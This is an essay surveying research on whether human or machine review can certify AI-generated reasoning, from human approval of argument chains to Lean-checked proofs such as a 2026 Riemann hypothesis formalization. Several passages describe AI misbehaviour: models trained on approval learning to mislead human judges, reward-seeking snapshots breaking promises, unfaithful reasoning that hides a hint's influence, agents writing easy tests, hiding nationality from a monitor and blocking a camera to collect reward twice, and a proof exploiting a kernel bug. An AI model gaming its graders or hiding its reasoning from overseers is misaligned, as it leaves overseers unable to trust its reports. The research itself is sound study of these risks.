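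*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked at whether scrutiny declines with experience, following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful out of habit, but the code may also have improved, or they may have learned what the agents do well. The approval rates alone can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how many defects the reviewers missed.

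People who are careful about one kind of approval aren't always careful about another. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did so, compared with 43% of those who reported no such incident or concern. Knowing about the risk may not make people careless, since heavy users probably both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Skipping some reviews can also be sensible if the action is harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), another study of how software practitioners handle these requests, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust.

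Deciding whether to let an agent run a command is different from deciding whether a claim follows from earlier ones, so these miss rates shouldn't be used for mathematical steps. But the problem with the 97% figure applies to any record of approvals. Reviewers who approved all 500 steps of a chain may have read a sound chain carefully, or they may have missed errors because they weren't paying attention. An organizer could find out which by adding steps with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

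## When the reasoning is shaped by the wish for approval

Tests with planted errors measure how often reviewers miss errors of that kind. A model's own errors may be harder to spot, and can become more so over time even if reviewers stay just as careful. Developers often train a model on people's approval, or have it write many chains and keep the ones people approve. Both practices favour sound chains, but also flawed chains whose errors people overlook.

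### How selection changes the odds

Suppose a model writes 1,000 chains, 100 of them sound and 900 flawed. Reviewers pass 90% of the sound chains and 5% of the flawed ones, or 90 sound chains and 45 flawed ones. A third of the approved chains are therefore flawed, even though the reviewers caught 95% of the bad ones. That share rises quickly if more flawed chains pass:

| Flawed chains that pass | Sound chains approved | Flawed chains approved | Flawed share of approved chains |
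|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20% | 90 | 180 | 67% |
| 40% | 90 | 360 | 80% |

The pass rate for flawed chains can rise without any change in the reviewers, because it is an average over errors that are easy and hard to notice. Suppose 855 of the 900 flawed chains contain errors that every reviewer notices, and the other 45 contain errors that no reviewer notices. A developer now trains the model on the 135 approved chains until everything it writes resembles them. Two-thirds of its new chains are sound, up from a tenth, but reviewers can't catch any of the flawed ones. The pass rate for flawed chains has risen from 5% to 100%, although the earlier formula for residual error treated it as fixed.

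Repeated selection can even make the model worse. Suppose reviewers still reject 10% of sound chains in each round, perhaps because those chains are hard to follow, but always approve the 45 with invisible errors. After ten more rounds of approval and retraining, about 59% of the approved chains would be flawed.

Flawed chains can be selected for approval even without training. If a problem is too hard for the model, every chain it writes will be flawed, but someone can keep submitting new attempts until one passes. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 20 will pass about 64% of the time. Anyone relying on an approved chain should therefore ask how many other attempts the reviewers rejected.

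### Evidence from training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training of this kind makes errors harder for people to catch. RLHF is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers usually train one model to predict people's ratings and then train another to score well on those predictions. The experiment used small language models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of these judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong output.

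| Task | Training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests, to imitate how people check | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the training, but accuracy hardly improved. The evaluators spent about as long on each judgement as before, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained a model directly on correctness, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

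Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with this experiment. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model didn't have the information it needed to answer. The model that scored its answers wasn't given the passage. When they reran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but think the original study probably exaggerates how much this happens.

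The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. It is more informative about cases where a model can't find the right answer but can still earn a reward for a convincing one, which may include research problems beyond the model's ability.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do when their grader rewards something different from what their developers want. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

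The models were snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the grader's supposed preference mattered much more later in training.

This doesn't show that people miss more errors in such a model's proofs. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, when the grader rewards the right thing, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. So a good record on problems with known answers may not carry over to problems whose answers the reviewers can't check.

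### Errors that nobody can find

People sometimes know that an argument contains an error but can't find it. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into this problem in 2020 while testing *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend opposite answers and keep breaking the disputed claim into smaller ones until a human judge can settle one of them directly. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater couldn't locate. They call such arguments *obfuscated arguments*.

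Their simplest example uses the product of two large primes. Suppose someone argues that this number is prime by dividing its possible factors, from 2 up to its square root, into 1,000 ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. A standard test quickly proves that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so a reader knows that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false, but not which one. Without a practical way to find the factor, the reader can only say that each claim is about 99.9% likely to be true. Dividing the ranges further produces smaller claims that are even more likely to be true.

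Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the judge can see that checking the standard test is easier than finding a factor. The physics questions in their experiments were harder, and they found no reliable way to tell the obfuscated arguments from honest ones, which could also be long and depend on every part being right. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to side with the honest debater.

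They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors would overturn it. A long chain in which every step matters meets neither condition. Having an honest expert write out every step may not help, because an expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer yet unable to write an argument of reasonable length that a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a computation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

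*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities. One AI system, the *prover*, divides a claim into subclaims, and another, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The two systems repeat this with smaller subclaims until people can judge one directly. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it correctly identifies.

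Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 90% probability of being true, on the basis that exactly one is false. These estimates are consistent with rejecting the conclusion, just as the author in the preface paradox can trust each of her claims but not the whole book. A prover that can't identify the range containing the factor will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

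An honest prover is guaranteed to be able to win under two main conditions. The prover must be able to answer every subquestion it raises, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a small number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority requires overturning a quarter of those studies, so ρ is 4.

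A chain that needs all of its 500 steps is much less stable. If one random step is wrong, each step has a 1/500 chance of being the wrong one, but the argument always fails, so ρ is 500. Repeatedly halving the chain reduces ρ to 2 at each level but takes nine levels. With d levels, the reward guaranteed to an honest prover is 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, which is about one-thousandth here. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, their method saves work over checking the full argument when the argument is very stable. It therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence better than it suits long proofs.

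An honest estimator needs no stability to beat a dishonest prover on average, and it needs only somewhat more computing power than the prover. The method therefore rejects some correct but fragile arguments to avoid accepting false ones. But its guarantees hold only on average over many questions, provided the final human judgement is correct. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now coauthors, found and fixed the error.

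### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A model may write an error-free chain of reasoning and still have reached its answer some other way. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to a question, such as an expert's supposed opinion. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

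*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The exact rates depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. In one comparison, three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

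Which text people read also matters. Many models write a long draft before a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the draft but not in the answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two-thirds of cases.

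Even a complete draft may not show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran models many times from different points in their reasoning to see how each step changed the likely answer. In one solution, two passages looked like equally useful checks for mistakes, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language-model judges that read the text were poor at picking out such steps. Most of these tests used small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

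None of this need matter for a self-contained proof, because whether a step follows from earlier ones doesn't depend on how the author found it. Mathematicians often publish a tidier argument than the one that first convinced them. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from their own reasoning, because the judge lacks the debater's expert shortcuts. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, similarly distinguish *legibility*, which lets a reader check a solution, from an account of how the model reached it.

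But few proofs in ordinary prose are entirely self-contained. Referees who skip a routine-looking passage trust the author to have worked it out, so the less of a proof a reader checks, the more it matters where the proof came from.

The problem is more serious for a recommendation than for a proof. A valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, but a recommendation based on true statements can still be wrong because of a fact they leave out. Suppose a model recommends a drug because the prompt hinted that the doctor preferred it. Its written reasons might all be true and relevant, and a panel could correctly approve each one. If the model had left out a dangerous interaction with another drug, there would be no wrong step for the panel to find.

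A panel that knows the subject well can reasonably judge the reasons on their merits, as an appeal court does with a judge's opinion, and look for omissions itself. But people often consult a model because they don't know the subject well enough to notice what is missing. Du and colleagues also cite research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to reach the answer. This gives some reassurance about hard problems, but less about a recommendation the model could have made without writing out its reasons.

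### Training models to be easier to check

To make solutions easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became so strange that people given 45 seconds to judge each one were slower and more often wrong than with its earlier solutions. Training only for correct answers, like training for approval, can therefore make reasoning harder to check.

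They then trained the model alongside a much smaller one that checked its solutions. The model earned a reward for convincing the checker, with correct solutions in its *helpful* role and incorrect ones in its *sneaky* role. The checker trained on both kinds over several rounds. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the checker used in training was a model.

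The helpful model became more accurate during training, but ended up less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid it by reasoning however it likes and then writing a separate proof for the reader. To earn the helpful reward, a solution had to be correct as well as convince the checker. The method therefore relied on known answers, which new research problems don't have.

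*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which an early step makes it easier to win approval later. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step partly for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, rewards a step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the step led to.

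In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its programs did well on those tests but badly on a separate set of good tests. When it was trained with MONA instead, its programs did worse on its own tests and better on the good ones.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve each loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers set up the rewards so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, but not with MONA, the decisions came to depend on nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it in the rewritten applications. Another experiment used a simple simulated world, where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole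 and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera's view so that it could push in a second box and collect the reward twice, while an agent trained with MONA did not.

MONA can't help with a single step that is wrong but looks right, so the overseer's miss rate still matters. MONA may also prevent a model from learning good strategies that people wouldn't recognize in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but they advised anyone who uses it to make each step no larger than people can judge accurately.

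## Formal verification: what the computer checks and what people still must

A program that checks inferences doesn't get tired, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. People who rely on a formal proof must still judge whether the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, means what they think it means. They must also decide whether to trust the software that checked the proof.

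### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In Lean, a person or a model first writes the statement of a theorem in the formal language. The proof usually consists of *tactics*, short commands that tell Lean, for example, to simplify an expression or split an argument into cases. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains that Lean turns these commands into a single program, the *proof term*, which the kernel checks. The tactics don't have to be reliable, because the kernel should reject any bad proof term they produce.

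A proof can be a program because of an idea called *propositions as types*. Programming languages give each value a type, such as "whole number" or "list of names". In a proof assistant like Lean or Coq, a statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, illustrates this with two rules that turn out to be the same:

- If f is a function that turns things of type A into things of type B, and x has type A, then f(x) has type B.
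- If f proves "A implies B", and x proves A, then f(x) proves B.

The kernel checks a proof by applying a fixed set of rules to confirm that every part of the proof term has the right type.

A proof may also use *axioms*, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and most ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. An author can write the placeholder "sorry" where an argument is missing, but it then shows up in the list.

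In the earlier calculations, every approved step had its own small chance of being wrong, and those chances added up. If the kernel is correct, its miss rate is zero at every step. The remaining doubts concern the statement and the software, and they apply once to the whole proof. If there is a 1% chance that the statement is wrong and a 0.1% chance that the software has accepted a bad proof, the total risk is at most 1.1%, whether the proof has 500 steps or five million.

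### Gonthier and the four-colour theorem

In 2000 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, set out to prove in Coq that part of the computer code behind the newer proof of the four-colour theorem was correct. He succeeded, but he still didn't know whether his formal description of what the code should do was correct. He saw no other way to settle this than to formalize the proof of the whole theorem, which he finished in 2005. The description of the code then became one lemma among many, and Coq could check that it was strong enough for the rest of the argument.

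Gonthier says in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that a reader needs to understand only about 200 lines to confirm what he proved. Those lines define the real numbers, maps and colourings. The other 60,000 or so lines "need not be reviewed for correctness", because Coq checks them.

Those 200 lines need careful reading. A region must be connected, because a map whose countries have separate pieces can need more than four colours. Regions that touch only at a corner must not count as neighbours. Otherwise, four squares meeting at a point, together with the area around them, would need five colours.

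The proof also requires the computer to check 633 configurations, and a single one may involve 20 million cases. Gonthier wrote a program to do the checking and proved in Coq that whenever the program reports success, the configuration is reducible. After that, Coq only had to run the program, and each configuration took a few lines.

Tymoczko argued that people trust computer-assisted proofs partly from experience. That still applies to Gonthier's proof, which relies on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq. But Gonthier points out that none of these was built for the four-colour theorem, and people test them constantly on other work. Appel and Haken's readers, by contrast, had to trust programs written for that one proof.

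### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that certain special points of the Riemann zeta function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on one line (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the hypothesis and its generalization to a wider family of functions.

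Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code totaling 17,374,215 lines. Torres reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, roughly 25 times the length of the proof that classifies the finite simple groups. According to Fukui, Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it would be inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read.

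Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions to organize their checks. Human experts review additions to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

| Buzzard's question | How people checked the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined |
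| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independently written ones checked the exported proof |

The third question matters because code can redefine a term so that a theorem looks right but means something trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and compared Alpöge's theorem with that version. The kernels then checked an exported copy of the proof that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

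In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports the checks he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five final theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel accepted every file again when he reran it. A separate kernel, nanoda, then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas that the theorems depend on and found no errors. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

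Human approval could not have produced that confidence. Even if each of those 1,484,729 items had just a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong after people approved it, the chance that all of them were sound would have been only about 23%.

Repeating such checks can require a powerful computer. Buzzard recalls in his Xena post that when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

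On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a new version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines. It proves the same five statements, so nobody had to review them again. By the next day Rubinstein had run it through six kernels, and all six accepted it. If authors rewrote a long prose proof this heavily, referees would have to start almost from the beginning.

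People still had no complete explanation of why the theorem is true. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft he wrote with the help of several models, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen claims that it doesn't prove. So, at least for formal proofs, a community can certify a theorem before anyone has grasped the whole argument, which answers one of the philosophers' questions. Fukui concludes that human review now belongs before the proof, to decide what the formal statement should say, and after it, to work out why the statement is true.

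### Statements that say the wrong thing

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right at first glance:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

The statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> does not equal c<sup>n</sup>. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but won't accept a proof of it. Anyone who tried to prove it would therefore discover that something was wrong.

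A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all a and b that are at least 0. If a model writes "at least 1" instead, the theorem is still true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but the theorem doesn't cover a = ½ and b = ⅓.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, planted a mistake of this kind. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The planted version replaces an exact equality with a subtraction, and subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. As a result, 3 + 3 passes as a way of writing 20, or any other even number from 6 up. All six kernels accepted the proof, although trying the number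 20 is enough to expose the mistake. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the wrong sum for every one except 6.

Those statements fit on a line or two, but others depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups. To be sure what it proves, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the *sporadic* groups, which belong to none of the infinite families in the classification. The definitions are in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

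No kernel can check whether a definition matches what mathematicians mean, so people must read the definitions, and the chance that they miss an error grows with length. If a reader missed one error in every 10,000 lines on average, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one remained in those 5,600 lines.

Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This reasoning is persuasive for most errors, but the theorem could still be proved if a definition were so loose that it also covered groups that don't belong.

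Sometimes the formal statement is correct but isn't the theorem people care about. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases in OpenAI's release. One is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

Mickus and Petkevičius found a similar problem when they audited a collaborative project to find faster ways to multiply large whole numbers. The project's website marked five of its ten goals as "Proved", but only three of those proofs established the full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session, a DeepSeek model wrote 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none was part of a proof of the open goal. The number of accepted theorems is therefore a poor measure of progress.

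Models can help compare formal statements with informal ones, but they also make mistakes. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as properly formalized were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weaker statements, but it accepted only 52.4% of the correct ones. Someone using GPT-6 Sol as a filter would still have to review nearly half of the correct statements by hand.

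Once people have approved a statement, a program can at least check that nobody has changed it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), which formalizes part of a result about quantum computing, describes a check that regenerates the formal statement and compares it byte for byte with the approved one.

A formal proof also doesn't certify the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of certain equations for fluid flow can break down. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is still true. But someone who uses a lemma from the written paper elsewhere may be relying on a claim that no kernel has checked.

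Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can perfectly translate every text into formal language. A number theorist can still read the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis and see that it states the hypothesis correctly.

### A false proof that two kernels accepted

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug.

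A week later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published an explanation, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Users can define new types of object in Lean, and a definition can nest one type inside another. When the kernel processed such a definition, it dropped any part that the definition never used, without checking it. Someone could put a badly formed expression in an unused part and use it to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The part of Lean that reads ordinary code would have rejected the expression, but a program can bypass that part and send a definition straight to the kernel.

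On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel missed, but the version in use was a week out of date and had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. Lean's own comparison program offered no protection either, according to the release notes for Lean (2026).

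A second checker gives less protection if a model keeps changing a proof until both accept it, because repeated attempts select for errors that both checkers miss. The same problem arises when a model revises its reasoning until people approve it.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that extra checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. But Lean's release notes describe another bug that led both Lean's kernel and nanoda to accept a false proof, so an independent checker can share a kernel's mistakes.

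Lean's developers responded by proving that a kernel can't accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved correct in this sense under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Lean's original kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory contains no contradiction. A compiler fault could still make con-leche work incorrectly, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. A single compiler fault is unlikely to affect both versions. Both were among the kernels that checked the Riemann proof.

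De Moura warns that the current method of running extra kernels won't scale to the billion-line libraries some people now propose. Length can therefore still be a problem for the computer, even if the human reader no longer has to worry about it.

The errors that remain in verified software tend to lie outside what was proved. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a passage describing a test of a file-compression library that its developers had proved correct in Lean. Automated testing and Claude eventually found two faults, with difficulty, and both were of this kind. One let an attacker make the program stop responding, which no specification had ruled out. The other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

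### Is a checked proof enough?

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026), the best-known critics of formal proofs, restate for the age of AI the argument they made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem through a social process. Their three objections to machine-checked mathematics concern the specification, the trustworthiness of the checker, and the usefulness of a proof that nobody can read.

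**Specification.** In 1750 Leonhard Euler stated that every solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of its corners, edges and faces. But V − E + F is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on a definition that excludes such solids. DeMillo and Lipton argue that the definitions in a formal proof can be just as wrong, and that people must spend days examining them before they can judge the result.

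They are right that this work remains, but a proof assistant helps with part of it. If Euler's definition had included the picture frame, the formula would have been false and the proof would have failed. The danger is that a definition leaves the frame out without readers noticing, so the proof succeeds and they apply the formula to frames anyway. This risk was much lower for the Riemann hypothesis, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib before Alpöge released his proof.

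**Trusting the checker.** In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that you can't trust a program just because you've read its code, since the compiler that translates it may be corrupt. DeMillo and Lipton say that readers of an AI-written formal proof must trust the model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. Readers don't need to trust the first two, because the kernel checks the finished proof no matter how a model produced it. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that automated checking is fragile, but Buzzard notes that the three withdrawn papers came without Lean code, so no kernel had checked them.

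Their worry about shared libraries is more serious. If one false lemma gets into a library, anyone can use it to prove anything, and much later work may depend on it before somebody notices. But after fixing a kernel, people can recheck every proof in a formal library and see which ones fail.

**Usefulness.** DeMillo and Lipton say that a formal proof nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified. They think a proof's value lies in ideas that other people can use elsewhere, and they challenge AI developers to present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions about it. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that, a year before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg said "That's not a proof" about a hypothetical huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

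A proof checker's yes-or-no answer is enough for someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization, and a checked proof provides both. DeMillo and Lipton's challenge would test whether anyone can explain a result, and a correct proof could easily fail that test.

Cohn (2026) makes a stronger case for understanding in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*. He argues that people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know about it, so useful answers can't be separated from the understanding behind them. This applies to specifications because someone who doesn't understand the subject is poorly placed to say what a theorem about it should state.

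Formal proofs can also lead to understanding. Having to make every step explicit pushed Gonthier to look for symmetries and simplifications. He found what he believed was a new way to define which maps can be drawn on a flat surface.

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, raises a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for Proofs and Prompts. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't *know* that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He sees a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean can do the sceptic's checking, but a mathematician who only reads the result misses the questioning that would have improved their own understanding of the subject.

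Friedman is right about what such a mathematician misses. But a certificate is for people who haven't checked the argument, so it always involves some authority. Its value depends on how good that authority is and whether a doubter can test it. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks on the Riemann proof, or write another kernel and try that, but nobody can rerun a panel's approval in this way.

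### Arguments about the world

A kernel can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether the premises are true of the world. Suppose a model recommends a drug for an 85-year-old patient. A formal version of its argument might prove that if the results of a certain trial hold for people of that age, and if the patient's kidneys work normally, then the drug's expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. The kernel can check that proof, including the arithmetic. A doctor still has to judge whether the trial applies and test the patient's kidneys.

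Mickus and Petkevičius sensibly suggest that a mathematical proof of "if H, then C" can count as complete as long as H stays visible in the statement. They record computer simulations separately, as evidence not checked by the kernel. A medical argument written this way would show people which premises they need to approve.

Moral arguments have the same structure, but people are less likely to agree on the premises. A kernel could verify that a policy is best, given the premise that the best policy is the one that saves the most lives. Someone who thinks that fairness between patients also matters can accept the proof and reject the policy. Adding a formal definition of fairness wouldn't settle this, because people disagree about what fairness requires. As with Euler's solids, an argument can be valid for the stated definition and still not cover the cases readers care about.

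Much reasoning about the world isn't deductive. As in the earlier example of a dangerous drug interaction, a fact that nobody mentioned can overturn a recommendation without making any of its stated reasons false. To turn the recommendation for the 85-year-old into a proof, the model would need to add the premise that nothing else about the patient matters. Only someone who knows the patient well could judge whether that is true.

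## Checking only the result

A formal proof still has steps, even though a computer checks them. Some results need no steps at all, because anyone can check the result directly. In 1769, according to Open Culture (2018), Euler conjectured that when n is greater than 2, it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. Four fifth powers, for example, could never add up to a fifth power. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, refuted this in two sentences and one equation:

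27<sup>5</sup> + 84<sup>5</sup> + 110<sup>5</sup> + 133<sup>5</sup> = 144<sup>5</sup>

The numbers on the left are 14,348,907, 4,182,119,424, 16,105,100,000 and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is 144<sup>5</sup>, so the conjecture is false. Lander and Parkin found the equation by a direct search on a CDC 6600. A reader doesn't have to trust the computer or the program, and the equation would be equally convincing if they had guessed it.

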